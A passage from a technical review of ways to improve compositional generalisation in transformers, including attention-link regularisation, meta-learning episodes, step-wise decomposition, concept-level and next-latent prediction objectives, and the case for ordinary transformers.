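*γ_ij* = max *α_ij* + max *α_ji*

where *α_ij* is the attention weight from one word to the other, and each maximum is over all heads and layers. Training adds λ times the sum of these scores to the loss, so a negative λ encourages attention between linked words and a positive λ discourages it. Because the formula uses the maximum, one strong head is enough for each link. Comparing models trained in the two directions can show whether this kind of localised attention contributes to good grammar, which is difficult to learn from a finished model.

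### Practising composition

Meta-learning changes the training tasks so that memorising answers does not help. Typically, each training episode introduces a small new language with a few examples, and the model has to interpret new combinations in that language. The same words may mean something else in the next episode, so the model has to learn how to combine meanings introduced in the current episode.

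Lake and Baroni used this approach for language tasks. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended it to puzzles about transforming shapes on a grid, and found that a small transformer could combine transformations in ways it had not seen in training. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) objects that Lake and Baroni's model still makes unsystematic errors. It argues that a system that had learned the rules should avoid such errors, not just score well on average.

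*A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) makes the network's task easier by training a transformer to perform only one step of breaking down an expression, with the grammar given in the prompt. It then applies the transformer repeatedly to its own output, so deeper expressions take more steps but not more layers. The step-by-step models of Pruthi and colleagues work similarly, and they generalised far better than models that answered directly. The intermediate results are visible, which makes the procedure easier to follow even if each step is no less distributed inside the network.

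None of these methods requires the network to localise anything. Any improvement in generalisation comes from the training tasks or from the division into steps.

### Predicting words with the same meaning, or the next state

Some training objectives reward a model for more than predicting the exact next token. *Improving Large Language Models with Concept-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2025) fine-tunes models to predict several tokens ahead, so that the pieces of a split word or phrase are scored together. Earlier work had done this only in pretraining, which takes much more compute.

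*Beyond Tokens* (2026) instead groups words that can replace one another, such as "mom", "mommy" and "mother", and trains a model to predict the group. These models had lower perplexity on ordinary next-token prediction and did better on text from new domains. This might make a model's knowledge of words less dependent on their exact form, but synonyms have little to do with how words combine. A related method in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) applies only to nouns, verbs and adjectives that are single tokens, so its targets have no parts to compose.

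NextLat, which *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) introduces, bears more directly on where a model keeps composed information. During training, a small additional network has to predict the final-layer activation at the next token, using only the current activation and the next token itself:

*h*_{t+1} ≈ *p*(*h_t*, *x*_{t+1})

An ordinary transformer can leave information at earlier tokens and retrieve it by attention. But for an additional network to predict *h*_{t+1} from *h_t*, *h_t* must already contain whatever *h*_{t+1} will need from the earlier text. In "The dog chased the cat", if the activation at "cat" is to represent the whole event, the activation at the second "the" would have to include the fact that the dog is chasing something. The objective therefore encourages the model to localise its summary of the text at the latest token. The additional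 network is not needed after training, so running the model takes no extra compute.

NextLat would be a suitable second objective for testing whether next-token training delays composition, because researchers can add it to an otherwise identical transformer. They could then check whether the model that combines word pieces earlier also does better on new phrases.

### The case for ordinary transformers

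These designs may be unnecessary if ordinary networks already learn to encode fillers and roles. McCoy and colleagues found such an encoding in GPT-OSS, which has no built-in mechanism for it, and Zhang and McCoy found one in small recurrent networks. On this view, training would produce binding anyway, and more varied data would help more than building it in.

Increasing model size alone does not seem to be enough to encourage composition. *COGITAO* (2025) trained transformers on visual puzzles with 100,000 examples and found no clear improvement on unseen combinations as the models grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters. Redhardt and colleagues found that scaling helped, but they also increased the number of training tasks. In vision experiments by Uselis and colleagues, accuracy fell by 27 to 95 per cent on unseen combinations, but training on more varied combinations helped even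 when the total number of examples stayed the same.

The tree machine's clearest advantage is with words that never appeared in training. Large language models rarely face this problem, because a tokeniser can split a new word into familiar pieces and the training text covers most words in many contexts. Unfamiliar combinations of familiar words are a more likely problem for these models, and on SCAN the tree machine handled those no better than a transformer did.

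The case for ordinary transformers is weaker when the goal is interpretation. McCoy and colleagues could describe GPT-OSS's activations only after choosing suitable roles for each task, whereas a tree machine's roles are built into its design. But the tree machine has only been tested on small, specialised tasks, and the sparse models whose circuits people can read in full are too expensive to scale up. Researchers who want to understand a capable language model today therefore still have to look for structure that training produced.
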